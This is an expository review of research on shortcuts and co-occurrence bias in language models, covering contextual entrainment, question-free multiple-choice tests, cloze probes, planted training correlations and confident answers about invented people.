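Most of the distractors in these tests had some connection with the question or its answers, and the unconnected ones did less damage. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that the distracting words themselves become more likely answers even without such a connection. A model gives a higher probability to almost any token that has already appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. This differs from co-occurrence bias because the pairing arises in the prompt rather than in the training text.

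They measured the change in a token's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability:

Δ = logit(token | context and question) − logit(token | question)

Each increase of 1 in a token's logit makes the token about 2.7 times as likely relative to a token whose logit hasn't changed. The experiments covered five models, from GPT-2 XL to a Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and four kinds of context: a true statement about the same relation, a true statement about another relation, a random token, and a false statement. All four kinds of context raised the logit of the distracting token, and false statements raised it most. For example, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" as the continent of Greece more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia".

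A model can still answer correctly when the context makes a distracting token more probable. The distracting tokens usually started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, so even a hundredfold increase often left them much less probable than the right answer. In a test on capitals with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the context moved the distracting city from an average rank of 1,757 to 38, but the right answer stayed in first place.

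The context even raised the right answer's logit in that test, from 19.5 to 20.7, because it made the expected kind of answer clear. The benefit is easier to see with an ambiguous prompt. Llama 3.1 continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" and "football". After a sentence stating that Russia's primary language is Russian, its top answers changed to words such as "Spanish". The added sentence doesn't contain the answer, but labelling it irrelevant in a test would obscure why it helped. Random and unrelated contexts usually lowered the right answer's logit slightly.

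Niu and colleagues traced entrainment to attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the position where the model predicts the next one. Some heads were already known to copy sequences. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, these heads promote B. Entrainment occurs even when A does not reappear. To find the heads responsible, they gave every head an on-off switch and trained the switches to widen the gap between the right answer and the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible.

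For capitals, this picked out 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. Turning them off on facts not used in the search moved the distracting city from an average rank of 38 back to 1,290, with little effect on the model's other abilities. The right answer's lead over the distracting one was 10.8 without any context, 7.7 with it, and 13.2 with the context and the heads turned off, so turning them off did more than undo the distraction. The search was for heads that widen this lead rather than return it to normal, so some of them may also favour the distracting answer in other ways.

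The heads differed between relations, but the sets partly overlapped. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) collected the heads found by at least 8 of 16 relation-specific searches. Turning off these shared heads, 2% to 4% of the total, reduced entrainment without harming performance.

Niu and colleagues saw the same effects in smaller and larger models, but they didn't measure how the strength of the effects changes with size. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Better and Worse with Scale*, using seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. After a false statement about the subject of the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", the logit of the false answer rose by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. After a random token, that token's logit rose less in the smallest model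 (0.82) than in the largest (1.97). A second model family, Pythia, showed the same two trends.

Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models get better both at copying from the prompt and at rejecting statements that conflict with what they learned in training. A random token contains no claim to reject. In the largest model, a false statement promotes its answer only slightly more than a random token promotes itself. Rejecting conflicting statements helps when the prompt is wrong, but it could hurt when the prompt corrects an outdated fact.

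Liu and Chu measured entrainment on whole sentences in newer models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with up to 72 billion parameters. They also found that it gradually declines with size. They used only meaningful sentences as contexts, so their result agrees with the decline that Kukreja and colleagues found for false statements, but they did not test whether the increase for random tokens occurs in these models. Liu and Chu's measure also includes ordinary sequence copying, because a model given the first words of a sentence from the prompt can complete it by copying the rest.

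## Tests with part of the question removed

A tester can also look for shortcuts by deleting words instead of swapping or adding them. Nobody can work out where a person was born without knowing who the person is, and four answer options shouldn't reveal the correct one without the question. If a model still does better than guessing, the remaining words contain a clue to the answer. Peng and colleagues used the same idea when they removed the sentence about Dolly from COPEN's items.

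These tests show only that an item contains a clue. A model that can use the clue when given only part of the question may not use it when given the whole question.

### How much a cue is worth

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a test on which BERT-large had reached 77%, close to the 80% average for untrained people. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the model picks which of two assumptions links the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

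The word "not" appeared more often in the right assumptions than in the wrong ones. Niven and Kao measured such cues with three quantities. A cue's applicability, α, is the number of items in which it appears in one option but not the other. Its productivity, π, is the share of those items in which the option with the cue is right. Its coverage, ξ, is α divided by the total number of items.

Suppose a test has ten items with two options each. "Not" appears in exactly one option in six items, and that option is right in four of them. The applicability is 6, the productivity is 4/6 or 67%, and the coverage is 60%. A program that picks the option with "not" wherever it can, and guesses on the other four items, should get 4 + 2 = 6 items right. With m options per item, the general formula is

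expected accuracy = ξπ + (1 − ξ)/m

Across the whole dataset, "not" had a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%, so this rule would score about 57%. On the test items alone, its productivity was only 52%, and the rule would score about the same. BERT must have used other cues as well, because its best run reached 71% when Niven and Kao trained and tested it on the assumptions without the claim or the reason.

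"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" argues that cues account for all of BERT's performance. BERT's best run scored 71% without the reason and the claim, and 77% on the full question. Adding only the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding only the claim raised it by two, which together make up the difference. This is weak evidence, because it uses the best of 20 runs each time, and the median run got worse with either addition.

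Their second experiment is more convincing. They negated each claim, which makes the other assumption the right one, and added the new items to the originals. Every pair of assumptions then appears twice with opposite answers, so a model that uses only the assumptions scores exactly 50%. BERT was given the complete items and scored no more than 53%. Like the minimal pairs in EWoK and COMPS, this test measures how a model performs when it is given the whole text.

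### Cloze probes without the subject

The subject is the natural part to remove from a cloze probe. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, removed it from the LAMA templates and tested BERT-large, which then had to predict, for example, where an unnamed person was born. The model's predictions were similar with and without the subjects, with a correlation above 0.6 in more than half of the 41 relations.

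Such default answers score well on LAMA because the five most common answers to a relation cover, on average, 48% of its items. Cao and colleagues built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same relations but with every answer equally frequent, so that the top five cover only 8%. BERT's predictions were nearly as concentrated on WIKI-UNI, where its five most frequent answers made up 52% of them, compared with 58% on LAMA. Its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

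Cao and colleagues conclude that earlier scores mainly measured how well a template's default answers fit the dataset. Frequency dependence may also explain some of the drop, because giving every answer equal weight brings in more obscure places, and facts about them are probably rarer in the training text. A program that always gave the same answer for each relation would score only about 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, a tenth of BERT's result, so BERT was getting a good deal of information from the subject.

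In their analysis of templates for eliciting where a person worked, "X used to work in Y" scored 11.0%, while "X was born in Y" scored 40.3%. The second template expresses the wrong relation, but the model's default answers to it are closer to the right answers in LAMA. Researchers who pick templates by their scores may therefore be improving a model's guesses rather than its recall.

The subject's name can also contain a clue. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, found that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais but wrongly gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor. BERT seems to have based its answers on how the names sound.

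One study measured how much models rely on names by removing facts from LAMA that a model could guess from the subject's name. One filter deletes a fact if the name contains the answer, as "Apple Watch" contains its manufacturer. This removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. A second filter, for relations such as nationality and birthplace, uses BERT to predict the language, city or country associated with each part of a person's name. It deletes the fact if the right answer is among the top three predictions for any part.

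BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% on the original facts to 20.2% on those left after the deletions, and the larger BERT-large's fell from 30.6% to 23.0%. Removing easy items lowers any model's score, so these drops alone don't show that the names made the items easy. But Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT-base in which a vector for the person or thing replaced its name. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the deleted items were not much easier for a model that wasn't given the names. This version may still have relied on co-occurrence, because the vectors came from a method that learns which words appear around each entity in Wikipedia.

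### Multiple choice without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) started the recent debate about multiple-choice tests with *Artifacts or Abduction*. They gave four open models only the lettered options from three tests: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues). The models first saw 5 to 25 solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, they scored higher than a rule of always choosing the most common correct letter, by up to 33 percentage points.

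Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations, one of which was that the models had memorised the tests. They kept the question but left the options blank or made all four identical, so only a model that had memorised the letter of the correct answer could do well. None did much better than the baseline, although this check would not detect a model trained on the same options in a different order.

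Another possible explanation was that some options look right on their own. The models did worse on ARC and MMLU when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four, so they were apparently also comparing options, for instance by looking for the odd one out.

The remaining explanation was that models work out the missing question. Each model wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as choosing from the options without writing a question first. The researchers examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 wrote an answerable question for ARC options and then picked the right answer. Its question meant the same as the original in 42% of them.

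Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much information the options contain about the right answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items not used in training. Chance accuracy differs between the tests because they have different numbers of options, so the last column of the table gives the model's gain over chance as a share of the largest possible gain.

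| Test | Chance (%) | Options only (%) | Distance covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |

MMMU-Pro asks about images, but the model got 51% right without seeing the picture or the question. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may reveal the answer.

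### Whether the clue matters when the question is there

Chandak and colleagues say that a model need not use such clues when it also has the question. Scores like these therefore don't measure the share of a benchmark that models get right by cheating, though they are often read that way. The study's figures suggest how large the difference could be between the clues available and the clues a model uses. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone before the special training and 41% after it, so an ordinary model that is only prompted misses much of the information in the options.

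A second difficulty is that inferring the question from the options can require knowledge. Someone who sees a list of a soda can, polystyrene plates, motor oil and medicine might guess that the question is about recycling and choose the can. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a tool for finding flaws in benchmarks, accounts for this by having three leading models choose an answer from the options and then guess the question. It counts a shortcut only if the models choose correctly and the question they guessed differs in meaning from the real one. On TruthfulQA, this rule reduced the apparent rate of shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

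The reduction may be too large. The BenchMarker audit also found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online, so a model might recognise the options and recall the question instead of inferring it. Because the models guess the question after choosing an answer, a match doesn't show that the guessed question guided the choice.

In the same audit, Balepur and colleagues also tested more directly whether clues raise ordinary scores, by giving ten models the complete items from 12 benchmarks. Accuracy averaged 77% both on items with shortcuts and on items without, and removing the items with shortcuts didn't change the ranking of the models. If the models relied heavily on these clues, we would expect higher accuracy on the items that contain them. The two groups of items may differ in difficulty, which could hide a modest effect, but a large one seems unlikely.

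BERT's sharp drop in accuracy on the mirrored arguments seems to suggest the opposite. The difference is probably due to training, because Niven and Kao had fine-tuned BERT on more than a thousand items that contained the same cues, whereas the ten newer models answered without benchmark-specific training. To settle the matter for current models, researchers could keep the options and change the question so that a different option becomes right, as Niven and Kao did with claims.

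### Legal options that stand alone

Screening a test with one model doesn't stop other models from answering it without the questions. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) studied 11,990 four-option items from Ukraine's exams for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, saw only the options, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov removed every item it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, still without the questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the screening, scored 51.5%.

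Scores without the question need a correction, because some models favour a letter. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the screened items, and A was right on 29% of them. Let qⱼ be the share of a model's answers that fall on letter j, and gⱼ the share of items for which j is right. A model that ignored what the options say would be expected to score

habit = Σ qⱼ × gⱼ

For Llama this comes to 28.7%, close to its actual 29.2%, so its score above 25% is not evidence that it used the content of the options. After this correction, GPT-5.6 still had an excess of 26.5 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0, GPT-5.4 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.1. None of the other 14 models exceeded 3.1 points.

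When given only the options, the strongest models seem to have relied on knowledge of the law rather than surface patterns. Choosing the longest option would score only 27.8% on the full set, and searching Ukrainian legislation for the options' exact words would score 12.8%. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform minor everyday transactions, and a wrong one is to perform "various" everyday transactions. A reader who knew the civil code could recognise the first as a legal phrase without seeing the question. Answering this way requires knowledge of the law, but not the ability to apply it to the question.

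Memorisation is another possibility, because the questions have been public since 2024. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests some exposure, but neither was better at answering those items without the question. Ovcharov didn't run this check on GPT-5.6, which had the largest excess.

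On the same probe, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, which is slightly below chance. LEXam's answer options refer to statements in the question, as in "i and iii", so they mean nothing without it.

### Tests of hazardous biology

When a test is meant to detect dangerous knowledge, shortcuts can make a model seem more dangerous than it is, or a safeguard seem less effective. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep such knowledge out of models with 6.9 billion parameters by removing documents on risky biology from the models' training data. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions on topics related to biological weapons. The questions themselves are harmless and serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

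Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test. To find the items with clues, O'Brien and colleagues gave the options without the questions to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three were right on 405 items, or 32% of the test. If their correct answers had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 14%, so they were probably responding to many of the same clues. On the remaining 868 items, their scores without the question work out to between 27% and 34%, close to chance.

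The table shows the newly trained models' percentage scores on the full questions. The strong filter removed more documents than the weak one.

| Training text | All items | Items solvable from the options | Remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

Dropping the items that can be solved without the full question lowers the estimate of how much the unfiltered model knows, from 28 points above chance to 18. The strong filter's small advantage over the weak one also disappears. The main conclusion still holds, because with or without those items, the strong filter removes a little under half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance.

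The middle column is the most informative about the central objection. The strong filter lowered accuracy on these items by 24 points, the largest fall in the table. If the wording of the options were enough to solve them, a model trained on less biology should have done almost as well. Knowledge of biology evidently helps with these items too, so excluding them probably discards some real evidence of hazardous knowledge along with the clues.

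O'Brien and colleagues also scored 1,076 questions in a cloze format, without listing the options in the prompt. In this format, the filtered models scored at about chance. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a topic, did slightly better than filtering the training text when the questions were multiple choice, but slightly worse when they were in cloze format. A developer who used only one format could therefore rank the two safeguards wrongly, or be too confident that the knowledge was gone.

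### Filtering, rewriting and free answers

Filtering is the easiest remedy, but it protects mainly against the models used for screening. Ovcharov recommends screening with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller test. Even then, other clues can remain. Models prompted with only the answer options do worse on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, than on the original, but the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained did better on GoldenSwag.

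Rewriting the options can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the options from four to ten, which made guessing less successful but left more information in the options than MMLU had. The BenchMarker audit estimates that the share of items with a correct option marked wrong rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. In one question, the answer is "zero", but "does not change", which means the same thing, is marked wrong. Faulty items therefore partly explain the lower scores on MMLU-Pro.

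Ovcharov replaced the wrong options with the right answers to other legal questions, so that every option would be real law. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score without the question from 38.6% to 16.8%. A score so far below chance means the options still contain a clue, because a model could score higher by avoiding the option it would normally choose.

Free answers, as in SimpleQA Verified, avoid clues in the options. Chandak and colleagues call their version answer matching, because a second model checks whether each reply means the same as a reference answer. To compare ways of grading, they used Scott's π, which measures agreement beyond chance:

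π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, matching with a 1.7-billion-parameter model agreed almost perfectly with the program (π = 0.97). Agreement was 0.26 for multiple choice and 0.07 for choosing the most probable option in a cloze format. The low cloze figure is a reason for caution about the chance-level cloze scores on WMDP-Bio, although recalling biology is a different task from solving equations.

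On two harder tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, recent models used as matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Several models' rankings changed when they had to write their own answers, and scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points. The method cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when given options.

Answer matching works only for questions with a single right answer that a reader can identify without the options. Keeping only such questions removed more than half of the two tests and left a higher proportion of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example with a vague reply or several answers.

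Asking for free answers also doesn't remove clues in the question itself. A model that takes Daniel Ceccaldi for an Italian speaker because of his name can make the same mistake with no options to choose from, and it can still get credit for Jean Marais by guessing correctly from his name.

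## Experiments that plant or change correlations in training

Counts from existing text can't fully separate the effect of a pairing from the effects of fame or of exposure to the fact, but a researcher who controls the training text can. If two models train on texts that differ only in one pairing and then answer differently, the pairing caused the difference. Kandpal and colleagues came close to this by deleting documents from a web collection, but each deletion removed the pairing and the fact together. With invented people and places, researchers can change the pairing or the fact separately, and they know the model has never seen the facts before.

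These controlled experiments differ from the ordinary training of large models. Most use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Many fine-tune an already trained model on a small set of sentences, whereas ordinary training spreads facts over trillions of tokens. The planted correlations are often stronger and neater than natural ones. Invented people also have no wider biography that a model could use to check a guess. Although the experiments are good evidence of how a word pairing can affect a model, they are therefore poor evidence of how many everyday errors such pairings cause.

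### A planted link carries over to new people

People who live in Paris usually speak French, so a model that learns where someone lives can sensibly guess their language, but not which programming language they use. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested whether models treat these two kinds of association differently. They divided invented people into five groups and gave everyone in a group the same two attributes, such as a city and a language. They then fine-tuned five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on everyone's first attribute but only a fifth of the people's second attributes, and tested the models on the second attributes of the rest.

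One set of pairs matched real cities with their languages. The other four were arbitrary: cities with the wrong languages, countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with music. For each person, the researchers ranked ten candidates (the five values of each attribute) by probability, counting the top position as 0. The expected answer's average rank would be 4.5 if the ordering were random, and 2 if the model had learned only which kind of answer to give.

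With the real link, every model averaged between 0.00 and 0.13. With the arbitrary links, 17 of the 20 averages were below 2, so the models usually extended the link to new people. The clearest exceptions were two results for Qwen-2, at 3.63 and 4.55. The models could learn a link from as few as four people per group with both attributes.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. But the arbitrary links had no exceptions in the training text, so following them was a reasonable guess. The experiment shows that models will extend a link with no causal basis, but it does not show that they will keep following the link when they see evidence against it.

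A mathematical analysis of a one-layer model suggests why so few examples are enough. Training favours weight matrices W with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values:

‖W‖ = Σ σᵢ(W)

Roughly speaking, a small norm favours a few patterns shared by many people over a separate entry for each person. Storing "Paris" and "French" as one shared pattern requires a smaller norm, so a new person linked to Paris is also linked to French. The calculation is the same whether or not the link between "Paris" and "French" is causal.

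### Facts that a model can repeat but not use

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, studied why a model can repeat a new fact but still fail to reason with it. They invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and made each capital famous for an animal. For example, Andoria's capital is Copperton, which is famous for its lion.

They taught these facts through two kinds of text. The plain version stated each fact in ten different wordings, while the indirect version referred to the fact without stating it. For example, an indirect passage might describe Copperton as coloured green and three other cities as red, blue and yellow, then add that the capital of Andoria is coloured in green. To predict the last "green", a model has to connect Andoria with Copperton, but producing "Copperton" straight after "Andoria" doesn't improve its predictions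 here.

Zhang, Li and Wu describe the indirect text as free of statistical co-occurrence, because each passage mentions the wrong cities as often as the right one. This is true only within a passage. They drew the wrong cities at random, so across many passages Copperton would still appear with Andoria more often than any other city would. The change in what the model had to predict is probably more important.

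They first measured two ratios:

comparison ratio = P(Copperton | The capital city of Andoria is) / P(another city | The capital city of Andoria is)

negation ratio = P(Copperton | The capital city of Andoria is) / P(Copperton | The capital city of Andoria is not)

After training on the plain text, models had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1. They assigned Copperton about the same probability after "is not" as after "is", much as BERT had completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". After training on the indirect text, both ratios were clearly above 1. A model that had learned the fact but handled "not" badly would also have a negation ratio near 1, but this explanation is unlikely because the same models responded to "not" after the indirect training.

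The gap between the two kinds of training was larger on reasoning questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with plain text first and indirect text second. A two-step question combines two facts, as in "Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?"

| Model | Simple question | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 7 billion | 100 / 95.0 | 36.2 / 81.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 100 / 100 | 38.8 / 92.5 |
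| Llama 3, 70 billion | 100 / 97.5 | 35.0 / 91.2 |

Reversed questions, such as which city is famous for its lion, showed a similar gap. The smaller Llama scored 52.5% after the plain text and 97.5% after the indirect text. When asked which of two cities' animals runs faster, it scored 65% after the plain text and 84% after the indirect text, and Gemma scored 55% and 68%. Guessing would get 50%, so Gemma had learned little from the plain text that it could use for this task. The study also reports large gains on multiple-choice questions, but these are hard to interpret because two of the three indirect templates were themselves multiple-choice questions.

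Even after training on the plain text, the models correctly answered more than a third of the two-step questions, compared with the 5% expected from picking one of the 20 animals at random. Plain statements therefore taught them some usable knowledge, and the two kinds of training differ in degree.

Zhang, Li and Wu suggest that the tendency to learn co-occurrence doesn't depend on model size, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the smaller one after training on the plain text. But they trained the larger model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

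On MQuAKE-T, a set of real facts recently added to Wikipedia, the larger model did do better. After fine-tuning on plain statements, the smaller Llama answered 61.3% of multi-step questions and the larger one 77.9%. Fine-tuning on the indirect text raised these scores to 74.6% and 85.7%. The models could already answer more than 80% of the single-fact questions before any fine-tuning, so many of the facts were not new to them. Kang and Choi had changed which facts a model saw in fine-tuning, but these results suggest that changing how the text uses the facts matters more for reasoning.

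### Where the associations sit

To find where fine-tuning had stored the new facts, Zhang, Li and Wu reset the parameters to their original values a few layers at a time and checked which questions the model could no longer answer. After training on the plain text, answers to simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while answers to multiple-choice questions depended on changes in the lowest third. After training on the indirect text, both depended on the lowest third. They conclude that the model stores co-occurrence mainly in the middle layers and usable facts in the lower ones.

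This led them to a training method they call active forgetting. They fine-tune the model on plain text, reset the upper two thirds of its layers, and fine-tune it again on the same text. In the first pass, the model learns the co-occurrences and soon predicts the text as well as it can, so few prediction errors remain to make it learn the facts in a usable form. The reset brings the errors back and lets the lower layers continue learning.

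On the invented facts, active forgetting raised two-step accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2% for the smaller Llama and from 35.0% to 46.2% for the larger one. The gains were smaller on MQuAKE-T (4.9 and 2.2 points) and on questions about ordinary Wikipedia articles (2.1 and 1.3 points). The researchers chose the number of training passes separately for each method, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gains. Rewriting the text helped much more, but active forgetting doesn't require changing the text.

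As a control, Zhang, Li and Wu trained only the lowest third of the layers from the start, and reasoning didn't improve consistently. They infer that the model had learned the co-occurrences in those layers instead. If so, where a model stores a co-occurrence depends partly on which layers are trained.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, examined which type of layer stores a learned association. Most language models alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The researchers trained a two-layer model on sequences in which a trigger token was followed half the time by a token specific to that sequence and half the time by a generic token shared by all sequences. The model learned the generic pairing first. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the sequence-specific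 token a probability of about 0.98, so that layer had apparently stored the generic pairing.

Their analysis of a simplified model suggests why. At the start of training, a feed-forward layer can learn a fixed pairing from a few examples, while attention needs more examples as the vocabulary grows.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. Given "Madrid is located in", it assigned a probability of 0.499 to "the" and 0.079 to "Spain". When they simplified some of its feed-forward weights, keeping only the strongest patterns, the probability of "the" fell to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300. The original model had continued the prompt with "the north of Spain", so answering "the" would fail a one-word test without showing that the model had not learned which country Madrid is in.

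These results provide little evidence about where a model stores a pairing such as Canada and Toronto. Chen and colleagues define a distributional association as one that depends only on the last token, such as "the" after "in". They count recalling a fact about Madrid as reasoning, because it requires combining the subject with the relation.

### Confident answers about people who don't exist

A shortcut is more dangerous if it also makes wrong answers look reliable. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this with 20,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and an employer's city. They linked surnames to attributes, just as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. A number ρ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the link. With probability ρ, a person's attribute is the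 one assigned to the surname. Otherwise, a program picks it at random from all k possible values. A guess based on the surname is therefore right with probability

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With ρ = 0.9 and 50 possible cities, the guess is right 90.2% of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text about half of the people. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of people in the training text and of made-up people, whom they created by changing a known person's middle name. Any birthplace a model gave for a made-up person was therefore false.

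They compared five ways of detecting the false answers. Three use the model's token probabilities, on the assumption that the model is less certain when it makes something up. The other two use the model's internal state. One computes a score from its attention, and the other is a linear probe trained to separate true answers from false ones. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one, so 0.5 is chance.

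Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information. All of them got much worse as the link became stronger, and at ρ = 0.9 most were unreliable. The researchers found the same pattern when they continued training SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

The models' confidence was justified in the sense that the surname would correctly predict the birthplace of a new person from the same population about 90% of the time. The detectors failed because confidence in a good guess looks like confidence in a remembered fact. The test counts every such guess as false because the people don't exist, so the guesses look less reasonable than they would be for real strangers.

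Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this for kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide neural networks. In some regions of their artificial data, nearly all examples share a label; elsewhere, labels are random. Under the theorem's conditions, a learner that generalises well is also confident about unseen points in the regular regions. One that only memorises can easily distinguish training examples from new ones but can't predict the labels of new ones.

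A developer could instead train a model to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. When surname links were stronger, models trained this way refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. In a more detailed check, almost all of the lost accuracy on known people came from unnecessary refusals, not false answers.

The decline was similar in models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues describe these errors as immune to scaling, which is a strong conclusion to draw from models with at most 1 billion parameters.

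### The computer scientist and the wrong society

To look for the same problem in larger models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, the question set on which SimpleQA Verified is based. Nobody had planted a link in these models' training text, so the researchers estimated its strength from Wikipedia. They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and used a language model to pick out the names and terms in the question and the answer. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity between the set A of articles that mention the question's terms and the set B of articles that mention the answer's:

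J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between two terms is the number of articles that mention both, divided by the number that mention at least one. If 1,000 articles mention one term, 500 mention the other and 100 mention both, the similarity is 100/1,400, or about 0.07.

Models gave more confident and more consistent answers when the similarity was higher. For GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the detectors also became less accurate, and most were barely better than chance in the highest-similarity group. This part of the study is observational, like the corpus counts. Similarity can be high on topics that the model knows well, where confidence is appropriate. High similarity also doesn't show that a wrong answer was more strongly linked to the question than the right one.

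Wang and colleagues make that comparison for a question about which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model answered with the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. About 8 in 100 articles that mention either "computer scientist" or the Association for Computing Machinery mention both (a similarity of 0.0785), compared with about 1 in 100 for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (0.0099).

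Adve's own name was also closer to the wrong society (0.0006 against 0.0002), but these numbers are too small to mean much. If only one article linked her to each society, the difference could arise just because three times as many articles mention the Academy.

This is a plausible example of co-occurrence bias, but it is a single case that the researchers chose to illustrate their explanation. Removing "computer scientist" from the question and checking whether the answer changed would test the cue more directly.

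### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

The planted cue can also be grammatical. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on pairs such as Paris and France. They gave each subject area its own sentence structure, defined as a fixed sequence of parts of speech, and kept the wording vague, so a sentence might say only that a place "evidently shares an established relationship with" a country. They then asked the models for the second member of each pair, using the structure from either the pair's own subject area or another one.

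The table shows the instruction-tuned models' accuracy, first with the area's own structure and then with another area's. The opposite-meaning version replaces key words with antonyms without changing the structure, while the paraphrase changes the structure and keeps the meaning.

| Parameters | Training wording | Opposite meaning | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.44 |
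| 7 billion | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.75 / 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Accuracy on the training wording fell by 0.41 to 0.54 when the structure came from another area, and the drop was no smaller in larger models. Larger models handled paraphrases of an area's own sentences better, though. Base models showed broadly the same pattern as instruction-tuned ones.

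Shaib and colleagues interpret this as a spurious link between syntax and subject area that can override meaning. The vague wording makes that interpretation less certain. Paris has an established relationship with many things, and the structure of a training sentence was often the best clue to which one it was about, so a model that relied on structure was using the information available. The high scores on sentences with the opposite meaning are better evidence that the models made little use of the words. But structure alone wasn't enough, since the models gave the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time when random words filled the same structure.

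### When a common fact hides a rare one

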